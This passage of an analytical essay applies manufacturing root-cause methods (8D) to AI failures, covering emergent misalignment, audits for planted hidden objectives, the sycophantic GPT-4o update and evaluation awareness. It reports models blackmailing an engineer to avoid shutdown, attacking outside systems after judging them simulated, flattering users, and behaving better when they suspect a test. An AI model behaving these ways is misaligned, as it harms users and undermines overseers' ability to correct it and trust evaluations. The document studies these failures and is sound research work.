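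More than one internal explanation can fit the same behaviour. For example, a network can follow the rule "A or B, but not both" by checking for "A or B" and then excluding "A and B", or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A", with identical outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied such rules in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. It found that several circuits, meaning sets of connected parts, could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Tests that intervene on the network did not identify a single explanation, because several algorithms passed them and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

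The paper discusses the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it. This is reasonable for a repair, because a developer who can switch off the misbehaviour does not much care whether another explanation would have worked equally well. It is less satisfactory for preventing a recurrence, because two explanations that give the same control today may call for different changes in training.

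Emergent misalignment already has a rival explanation of this kind. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The toxic persona might be one visible part of that wider breakdown. The paper suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as each character did before. If the assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed intact, the breakdown would not be necessary for emergent misalignment. Until somebody runs that experiment, OpenAI's steering results fit both accounts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps: features describe activations in isolation, and explaining behaviour often requires a circuit that shows how features interact.

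A related worry is that a direction found in a misaligned model may describe only the damage, not its cause. OpenAI's dictionary came from the base model, which partly answers this, but the researchers chose latents from it by examining models that had already become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a small set of persona directions extracted before any misaligned model existed. It tests them for both necessity and sufficiency, each time against an equal number of random directions. Because the persona directions were extracted in advance, it is much harder to argue that they were chosen in hindsight to fit the damage.

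Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a component that caused the failure. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer partly compensated, so the change in the final output understated the disabled layer's contribution. Researchers can ablate several candidates together, or hold the later layers at their original values so that they cannot compensate. The second method measures what the component contributed in the original run, which is usually what investigators need for an incident report. A plain ablation measures how well the model performs without the component, which is what a developer needs to plan a fix.

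The most obvious problem is that strong steering can put a model in a state that no prompt or training run would produce. OpenAI says that adding a single direction can feel like a "blunt instrument", and that at strengths sufficient to cause misalignment, answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. Its limit of 10% incoherent answers excludes the worst cases, but a fluent answer can still come from such a state. Steering downward has the same problem, though it is harder to see. OpenAI subtracted as much of the toxic persona as it could without too much incoherence, which may have pushed the latent well below its level in a healthy model. The result shows that suppressing the latent reduces misalignment, but it does not measure how much of the misalignment came from the latent's rise.

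A better test would set the latent to levels that occur naturally. Researchers could set it in the original GPT-4o to its average level in a misaligned model, and vice versa. If the latent explains the failure, the two models should roughly swap failure rates. A partial swap would show how much of the failure the latent leaves unexplained.

### A mechanism is not yet a root cause

Even after a perfect result, investigators would still need to find what in training produced the representation. NHTSA's explanation, "intake valve fracture", was incomplete in the same way. The toxic persona is perhaps more like the white martensite in Ford's valves. It is close to the failure and absent from sound specimens, and investigators can use it to identify which part of the process to examine.

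OpenAI also tested why fine-tuning on wrong advice might strengthen the toxic persona latent. It steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well the model then predicted the fine-tuning data. Predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on nearly every set of correct advice. Training rewards better predictions, so training on wrong advice favours strengthening this latent, while training on correct advice generally does not. This connects the data to the latent, but it shows only that strengthening the latent would improve predictions, not that training improved them this way. Fine-tuning on wrong advice while holding the latent at its normal level would test the connection directly. If the model stayed well behaved, the misalignment must have depended on the latent.

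The next "why?" is about where the persona came from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the sources of their features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories are a plausible source, and they fit OpenAI's view that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them nasty. But they are still only a candidate cause, because nobody has shown that a model trained without them lacks the features.

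Steering a released model away from its toxic persona is containment in Ford's terms, because the next model trained on the same data would probably develop the same fault. Retraining on good examples may be no better. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the measured misalignment from a model that had learned insecure code. Retraining on correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the toxic persona stayed above its original level, so the mechanism behind the fault was still partly in place even though the test questions rarely detected it.

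### Why Anthropic wrote "weakly suggests"

Researchers deliberately created the faults in these experiments. Anthropic studied real faults when it examined the activations of the models that attacked outside systems during security tests. It wanted to know whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while its written reasoning described it as a simulation.

It used two tools to read the model's activations. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word, so it can show, for example, that a model is in a state that often comes before "perhaps". A natural language autoencoder is a model that translates activations into a paragraph of English.

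| What Anthropic looked for | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Signs of words such as "probably" where Mythos 5 called the setting simulated | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in matched text |
| "This is real" in the translated activations when the reasoning referred to a simulation | 44 of 234 actions |
| Stable signs of rationalisation when Mythos 5 told a questioner its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers |
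| The same signs when the research model said it would stop, then carried on | 10 of 210 answers |

Anthropic concluded that this evidence "weakly suggested" a gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, but called the results inconclusive on their own because the translating model can make things up and single-word scores are hard to interpret. It also noted that a translated phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text the model was writing, which was an argument that its setting was simulated.

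The numbers support that caution. Judging by the matched text, about 70% of the hedging signals would have appeared anyway (8.2 / 11.6 ≈ 0.7). For the 44 actions, Anthropic reports no comparison with a setting that really was simulated, so readers cannot tell how often the tool produces "this is real" by mistake. For the research model, Anthropic did make a comparison and found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, but it does not say how many such answers there were. If they were the 15 in which the model said it would stop and did, a signal rate of 10 in 210 would leave all 15 without a signal about half the time by chance (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48).

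All of this evidence is passive, because Anthropic reports no steering or ablation of whatever pattern lay behind the doubts. It could look for a direction that represents "this system is real", strengthen it in replays just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and count the attacks. If attacks became rarer, suppressed doubt would matter to the explanation. If they continued at the same rate, the doubt might be real but have no effect on the attacks, and the edited transcripts already provide some slight evidence for this. Without such an intervention, "weakly suggests" is the right description of what the read-outs show.

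### Checking the tools on planted faults

Researchers can check their tools by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators who don't know what the fault is to find it. Factory workers check a gauge in a similar way, by measuring a block of known length before they rely on the gauge.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model and for its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* notes that some of the teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. That is encouraging, but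 the trial involved only four teams and one fault, and the successful teams could search the data as well as the model. It therefore provides little evidence of what the tools for examining the model's internals would have achieved alone.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a larger scale. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

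| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access required | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | Control of the reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | Control of the chat format | 58.0% |

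Most of the improvement came from the helper model, which writes many varied prompts at once. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

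The tasks were different, so this result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's success with the toxic persona. OpenAI knew what the failure was, had questions that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a brief fine-tuning. The *AuditBench* agent had none of these, and its autoencoder tool listed the features active on 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often underused their tools, failed to separate signal from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. An incident investigator usually knows the failure but may lack a version of the model without it for comparison, so the investigator's chance of success is somewhere between those of OpenAI and the *AuditBench* agent.

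*AuditBench* also grades only whether the agent identified the behaviour, not whether it found the representation or training data that produced it, so a high score shows that a tool is good at finding candidates. To test all of D4, evaluators would need to plant two plausible causes, only one of them real, and check whether investigators could tell which to reject.

The test models need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. If an investigator found nothing in one of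 the other six, the tool might have been poor, or there might have been little to find. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven, but seven successes out of seven are still compatible with a true success rate of about 60%.

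## Why the failure was not caught, and what a working fix proves

Investigators can use a real fault to test the checks that missed it, just as they use a planted fault to test their own tools. Ford's full title for D4 is "Define and Verify Root Cause and Escape Point", but its text describes verification only for the cause. To verify an escape point, the team reruns the failed check on the faulty item to see whether it could have detected the fault.

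Suppose a plant tests the hardness of one valve per shift, and burned valves reach customers. The team tests a burned valve with the same gauge. If the reading is too high, the gauge works and the plant tested too few valves. If the reading is normal, the gauge measures the wrong property, and testing every valve would not have helped. The team should also measure some good valves, because a gauge that rejects everything would also reject the burned one.

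At D5 the team reviews the escape point again in light of its chosen remedy, and at D6 it improves the control there. If the team has misidentified the escape point, it may spend D6 strengthening a check that cannot detect the fault.

### Rerunning checks on AI failures

Rerunning a check is easy in software because the faulty version is usually still on file. The bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

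Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug, so Anthropic's review at the time probably could not have caught it. Anthropic's remedy is to give its reviewer more code. The rerun with Opus 4.7 supports that remedy only if the model misses the bug without the extra code, and Anthropic does not report testing this. Anthropic should also run some harmless changes through the same review to check that the reviewer doesn't report a bug in every change.

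Anthropic also tested its safeguards on the records of the three attacks on outside systems that it disclosed in July 2026. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three, but they were off, as is standard in security tests. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst attack however often it ran, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to judge the targets simulated.

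The check closest to the origin was Anthropic's testing before release. It had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope, so rerunning the old tests would only have produced another pass. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, which is good evidence that the new test would have caught the problem.

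### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

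OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through before release. The last column is an assessment based on that description.

| Check | What it showed | Could it have caught the sycophancy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | No, because none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
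| Safety evaluations | Nothing that stopped the release | Unlikely, because they dealt mostly with malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Users seemed to like it | Unlikely, because people often like agreeable answers |
| Hands-on review by experts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Partly |

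OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that research had become a release test. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

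The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard because one of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added a reward based on the same clicks. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whatever it has learned to do to get them. The withdrawn model would very likely pass the same A/B test again.

The expert review is harder to judge. OpenAI concludes that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, and it has promised to block releases over concerns like theirs even when the metrics look good. But a feeling that a model is slightly off is useful only if testers report it more often for bad updates than for good ones. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how many of them felt off to somebody. It could test whether the feeling is useful by giving testers the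 withdrawn version and several harmless ones without telling them which is which.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. By the same logic, these evaluations should fail the withdrawn version and pass the one before it. OpenAI's post gives no such results.

### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states flatly that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became overly supportive as a result. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which reads more like an engineering post-mortem.

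The second account is much less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each *may* have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up reward *likely* amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

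This wording suits the evidence, because OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. With three changes, each present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 versions of the update, and each would need several training runs to allow for chance. Testing the changes one at a time would take fewer runs, but it would not reveal a fault that appears only when they are combined, which is the kind OpenAI suspected.

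The rollback shows that the cause was somewhere in the update, because the old version behaved acceptably, the new one did not, and going back to the old one ended the problem. It doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. The emergency change to the system prompt shows even less about the cause. OpenAI says it pushed that change to reduce much of the harm quickly, but the change counteracted a sycophantic tendency that came from training, not from a missing line in the prompt.

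### Why a working fix is weak evidence

In 8D, a team verifies the cause before choosing a fix, but AI developers often have to work in the opposite order. They try a fix, and if the failure becomes rarer, they infer the cause from the fix.

How much the success of a remedy proves depends on how likely it was to succeed anyway. Suppose that a team gives its candidate cause an even chance of being right. If it is right, the remedy will work 95% of the time. If it is wrong, the remedy will still work 70% of the time, because the team has retrained the model on a lot of good examples and that suppresses many kinds of misbehaviour. After a success, the probability that the team has the right cause is

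(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

The fix's success raises the probability that the diagnosis is correct only from 50% to 58%. If fixes based on a wrong diagnosis worked only 10% of the time, the same result would raise that probability to 90%.

A fix can work even if the diagnosis is wrong, because it may suppress the symptom, as OpenAI's emergency prompt did. When several changes are made at once, as when OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered its training data, their success is weak evidence for any one of them. Sometimes the failure only appears rarer because the measurement changed.

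### A fall from 60% to 0.3%

The UK AI Security Institute faced the measurement problem when it gave newer Claude models the simulated exercises in which Mythos 5 had tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues report rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 (one run in 300) and zero for Opus 5.5, all too far below Mythos 5's rate for chance to explain the difference.

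But the newer Claude models also wrote far more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which measures how well a model behaves rather than how capable it is. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test may hold back for that reason, and the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that such models generally do. Evaluation awareness is a confounder because it changed along with the models' training and could have produced the same drop. The researchers wrote that they "cannot confidently attribute" the drop to better alignment.

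A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 is no better aligned than Mythos 5 and holds back only when it suspects a test. Since Mythos 5 hardly ever voiced suspicion, take 60% as the attack rate of an unsuspecting model. To bring the overall rate down to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to be suspicious in

1 − 0.003 / 0.60 = 0.995

or 99.5% of its runs. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is at least about 97%. If Mythos 5.1 suspected nothing in even a tenth of its runs, then awareness cannot be the whole explanation.

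We can't tell directly from the transcripts how often Mythos 5 suspected a test, because a model may suspect one without writing it down. It raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

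When Anthropic tested the same models in its own exercise, the rate of severe harmful actions fell from 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both organisations found an improvement, but Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about a hundred times as often in Anthropic's exercise as in the Institute's. The two tests count different actions, which may explain part of the gap. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A single awareness score would mix two beliefs that may have opposite effects, because a model may be more careful when it suspects an alignment test and less careful when it believes that nothing is real.

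Counting how often models suspect a test doesn't show how much the suspicion affects their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had reported that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but cheema finds little in the report about in which direction it changed the behaviour or by how much. An active test would weaken the model's learned representation of being in a test and repeat the same exercises. If attacks stayed rare, better alignment would be the more likely explanation for their rarity.

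### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has documented a remedy that fixed the test results without fixing the underlying problem. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for a remedy and what it concluded about the cause.

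They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misaligned runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also discuss ethics and values | 30 million | about 3% |
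| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

By these figures, the last two rows are equally good remedies, but they differed in a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the much smaller set of advice improved the model's results there, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

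So a developer who had only the blackmail test would have seen the failure disappear and might have closed the case. Anthropic's shorter public version, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that test. But Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar dilemmas, and later models may have read about the scenario in pretraining, since Anthropic had published it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four more failures in frontier models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

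### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible origins of the behaviour:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
2. It was a side effect of other training, such as training for new abilities.
3. Safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so when Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

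They conclude that the gap is "largely responsible" and add that the model most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Ars Technica put it more bluntly in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

Much of the evidence consists of remedies that worked. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the training did carry over to new situations. But such stories could have this effect whatever caused the blackmail. Showing that science fiction caused it would require pretraining a model without such fiction. The closest attempt so far, by Tice and colleagues, also removed most other text about AI.

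In another experiment, Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of the dilemmas when the AI was called Claude than when it had some other name. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character of Claude, so the model behaved worse when it played another character. The experiment does not show whether the worse behaviour came from pretraining or from training for new abilities.

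The researchers also trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning, and its misbehaviour declined. This counts against the first origin, because rewards that encouraged blackmail should have made it more common. They also take it as evidence against the second origin, a side effect of training for new abilities. But the run used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it could not have shown such a side effect.

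The most direct test of the gap was a small change to existing training tasks. The researchers took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. If safety training had failed because it contained only plain chats, this change should have helped, and the model did improve slightly faster on the dilemmas. The tools and new prompts were added together, so either could have caused the improvement. Still, the result is better evidence about the cause than the much larger effect of the stories, because unused tools would be less likely than stories to help if the diagnosis were wrong.

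Taken together, the experiments make a gap in safety training a well-supported cause. What filled the gap is still a candidate cause.

### When a fix does count as evidence

A fix is better evidence about the cause when the developer changes one thing at a time. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they removed one part of the recipe for their advice examples, the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution. Misalignment rose from about 1% to 19%, so the rewriting matters to the fix. An experiment on the suspected cause should also change one thing at a time.

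The developer should also write down a prediction before seeing the results, including what should *not* change. A prediction that flattery will fall to its earlier level while accuracy in maths stays the same is much easier to get wrong than "the model will improve", which fits almost any diagnosis.

The tests must be ones that nobody used while developing the fix. Leaving the test questions out of the training data is not enough, because a team that tries dozens of data sets and keeps whichever scores best on a test has fitted the fix to that test without training on it. This is why the separate audit was so informative in Anthropic's case. For recent models, the tests also need a check on evaluation awareness, because otherwise a model that has only become better at recognizing tests will appear fixed.

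Finally, removing the fix should bring the failure back, and adding the suspected cause to an unaffected model should produce the same failure.

OpenAI could have met all four conditions for the GPT-4o update. It would have retrained the update without the thumbs-up reward, kept the memory and data changes, and compared the result on a new sycophancy test with its prediction. Then it would have restored the reward and, separately, added the reward alone to the previous version's training. If the reward was the whole cause, sycophancy would disappear when the reward was removed and appear in both of the other tests. If OpenAI's second account is right and the changes acted together, adding the reward alone should produce milder sycophancy, or none.

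## Where the manufacturing standard does not fit trained models

OpenAI could test its explanation of the GPT-4o sycophancy because it still had an earlier version that behaved acceptably. Manufacturers usually have good parts to compare with bad ones, and 8D relies on this. It also assumes that the fault stands out from ordinary variation, that the team can test causes separately, and that it can remove the cause without changing the rest of the product. Ford's valves came fairly close to meeting all four assumptions, but trained models often do not. Some of the assumptions are false for a model, though a developer can meet others by running more experiments.

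### A product that never met its specification

In 8D, a problem is usually a departure from a standard that the product used to meet, so the team looks for what changed. Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional dilemma, but it had done so from the start. The assumption that something changed is false for failures like this.

This also makes it harder to list candidate causes. Anthropic's best-supported cause was a gap in safety training, which is an omission rather than a change. Any training run omits countless things, so the developer needs a clear requirement to tell which omissions matter.

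Developers often have no such requirement. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to making AI reliable. They would count a correct answer as a failure if its reasoning was invalid, and a refusal as a success if the model had noticed that its reasoning was unsupported. Scoring only the final answers would reverse both verdicts. Two investigators with the same transcripts could therefore disagree about which ones show the problem, even before either has proposed a cause.

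The on-and-off test is still possible, because the version without the failure doesn't have to be an earlier one. The developer can write the requirement afterwards and train the comparison model itself, so here verification only takes more work. But the result may not stay valid for long. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability applies to the exact configuration tested, so a developer who changes the model, the prompt or a tool has to retest whatever the change affects.

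### Failures within the ordinary variation

In the 1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart divided the causes of variation in manufactured products into two groups, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming later popularized as *common causes* and *special causes*. Common causes are always present and produce the ordinary scatter from one item to the next. A special cause, such as an overheating grinding machine, adds variation that the normal process does not. 8D suits special causes because the team can ask what was different about the bad items.

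Shewhart's control chart has limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and a result outside them suggests a special cause. Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and invents a reference in 2% of them. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

The limits are then about 0.7% and 3.3%. A rate of 6% on one day is a reason to look for a special cause. When the rate is 2%, twenty answers that day contain invented references, and the only difference between them and the other answers may be that the model's random choice of words turned out badly.

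Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by an AI system. If that system invents references at a steady rate, the failure has no special cause, so the standard is wrong to assume there is one. A five-whys analysis would still produce an answer, perhaps a vague prompt or a hurried analyst, but the same conditions may have been present for reports whose references were all real. Deming warned that adjusting a stable process after every bad result makes its output more erratic. A developer who adds a line to the system prompt after each embarrassing answer runs a similar risk.

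The developer can still ask why the rate is 2% and not 0.5%. This is a question about common causes, and the developer can answer it with an on-and-off test by changing the training or adding a check on sources, then measuring the rate over enough runs.

Telling the two kinds of cause apart also takes more data because AI failures tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Pony AI's monthly counts had about three times the variance that independent events would have, and Waymo's had about twice as much. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for the extra variance raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the chatbot's invented references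 clustered as strongly as Pony AI's events, the upper limit on the chart would rise from 3.3% to 4.3%, and a day at 4% would no longer justify an investigation.

### Two data sets that are each enough

Emergent misalignment violates the assumption that a team can test causes separately. The examples of wrong career advice that Paulo and colleagues used were so redundant that a small share was enough to cause the misalignment.

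As a smaller example of the problem, suppose the shop's chatbot learned to promise refunds by training on two data sets, answers from a generous support desk and posts from a customer forum. The results, averaged over enough training runs, are as follows.

| Data sets used in training | Conversations with a false promise |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 2% |
| Support desk only | 20% |
| Forum only | 20% |
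| Both (the released model) | 20% |

The team suspects the support-desk answers, so it retrains the model without them. The failure rate stays at 20%, and it is still 20% when the team puts them back. The team gets the same result with the forum posts. By the on-and-off standard, it has ruled out both data sets, although together they have a probability of necessity of (0.20 − 0.02) / 0.20 = 0.9. This is *overdetermination*, in which each of several causes is enough for the outcome. Adding the support-desk answers to a model trained on neither data set would have shown that they were a cause, but a team that does not yet suspect the forum posts has no reason to train that model.

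The main difficulty in finding such causes is the number of model versions to test. With ten suspect data sets, there are 1,023 ways to remove one or more, far too many to try. A smaller test compares 22 versions: one trained with all ten data sets, one with none, ten that each leave out one, and ten that each include only one. This finds any data set that is necessary or sufficient by itself to cause the failure. It would miss the causes of a failure that occurs whenever at least two of three particular data sets are present.

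The assumption fails outright if someone asks how much of the failure each data set caused. Removing one data set alone eliminates none of the 18 extra percentage points, while adding one alone produces all 18. These results are consistent with each other, but they don't establish each data set's share of the failure.

### What counts as an actual cause

Lawyers call the removal test the "but-for" test: but for this event, would the harm have happened? Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition of actual cause that handles cases in which the but-for test fails. It builds on two earlier versions that Halpern, a computer scientist, wrote with Judea Pearl. In outline, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

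1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while the investigator holds some other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

For the chatbot, let A = 1 if the developer used the support-desk answers, B = 1 if it used the forum posts, and F = 1 if the rate of false promises is above 10%. The table then gives F = max(A, B), and in the released model all three are 1. Changing only A to 0 leaves F at 1 because B is still 1, and changing only B to 0 leaves F at 1 because A is still 1, so neither source alone is a cause. Changing both to 0 makes F = 0, so the two together are the cause. Halpern calls each of the two "part of a cause".

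The two earlier definitions let the investigator suppose, subject to some further checks, that the developer had never used the forum posts. F then depends on A alone, so the support-desk answers count as a cause in their own right. By the same reasoning, so do the posts. In Halpern's example, a forest fire follows an arsonist's match and a lightning strike, either of which could have started it. Under the 2015 definition, each is only part of a cause in this case, but each would be a full cause if the fire had needed both. The distinction is useful to a developer because it affects the fix. If the false promises had needed both data sets, removing either would have stopped them, but here the developer has to remove both.

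Holding other facts fixed matters when one cause produces the outcome before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is the cause and Billy's is not. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern preemption.

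Training can produce the same pattern. Suppose the chatbot was trained on the support-desk answers first and learned to promise refunds from them, so that training on the forum posts had no further effect. The support-desk answers would then be the only actual cause, yet all four rates in the table would stay the same. A checkpoint saved between the two data sets would show that the forum posts were not a cause, because its rate would already be 20%.

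Halpern does not claim to have proved the definition right and knows of no convincing way to do so. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour, who describe a gang killing in which the leader is the only cause of the death under Halpern's theory. In a rival approach, a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, so each of the chatbot's data sets would count as a full cause. Under either definition, the developer has to remove both data sets to repair the chatbot. The developer also still needs the experiments, because training the four versions is the only way to learn that F = max(A, B).

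### Removing a cause without changing the rest

The manufacturing standard is based on the assumption that a cause can be removed without changing anything else, as when a plant replaces a burned valve and leaves the pistons alone. Taken literally, this assumption is false for every training-level cause, because a model's training examples all act on the same weights and removing any of them changes the whole model slightly.

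The test assumes that the removal changes nothing else that affects the failure. When Tice and colleagues filtered a model's pretraining data, for instance, they removed stories about bad AI along with most other text about AI. Replacing only the stories with neutral text about AI would separate the two effects, so in this case the developer can meet the assumption with another training run.

Rewards can be harder to separate into parts. A user may give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up because it is accurate, flattering, or both. OpenAI can remove the whole thumbs-up reward, but removing only the part that favours flattery would require new, separate ratings of flattery.

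### The objection that accidents have no root cause

Some safety researchers think the idea of a root cause fails even in factories and aircraft. Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, each of them necessary but none sufficient alone. On this view, naming one of them as the root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a need to blame somebody.

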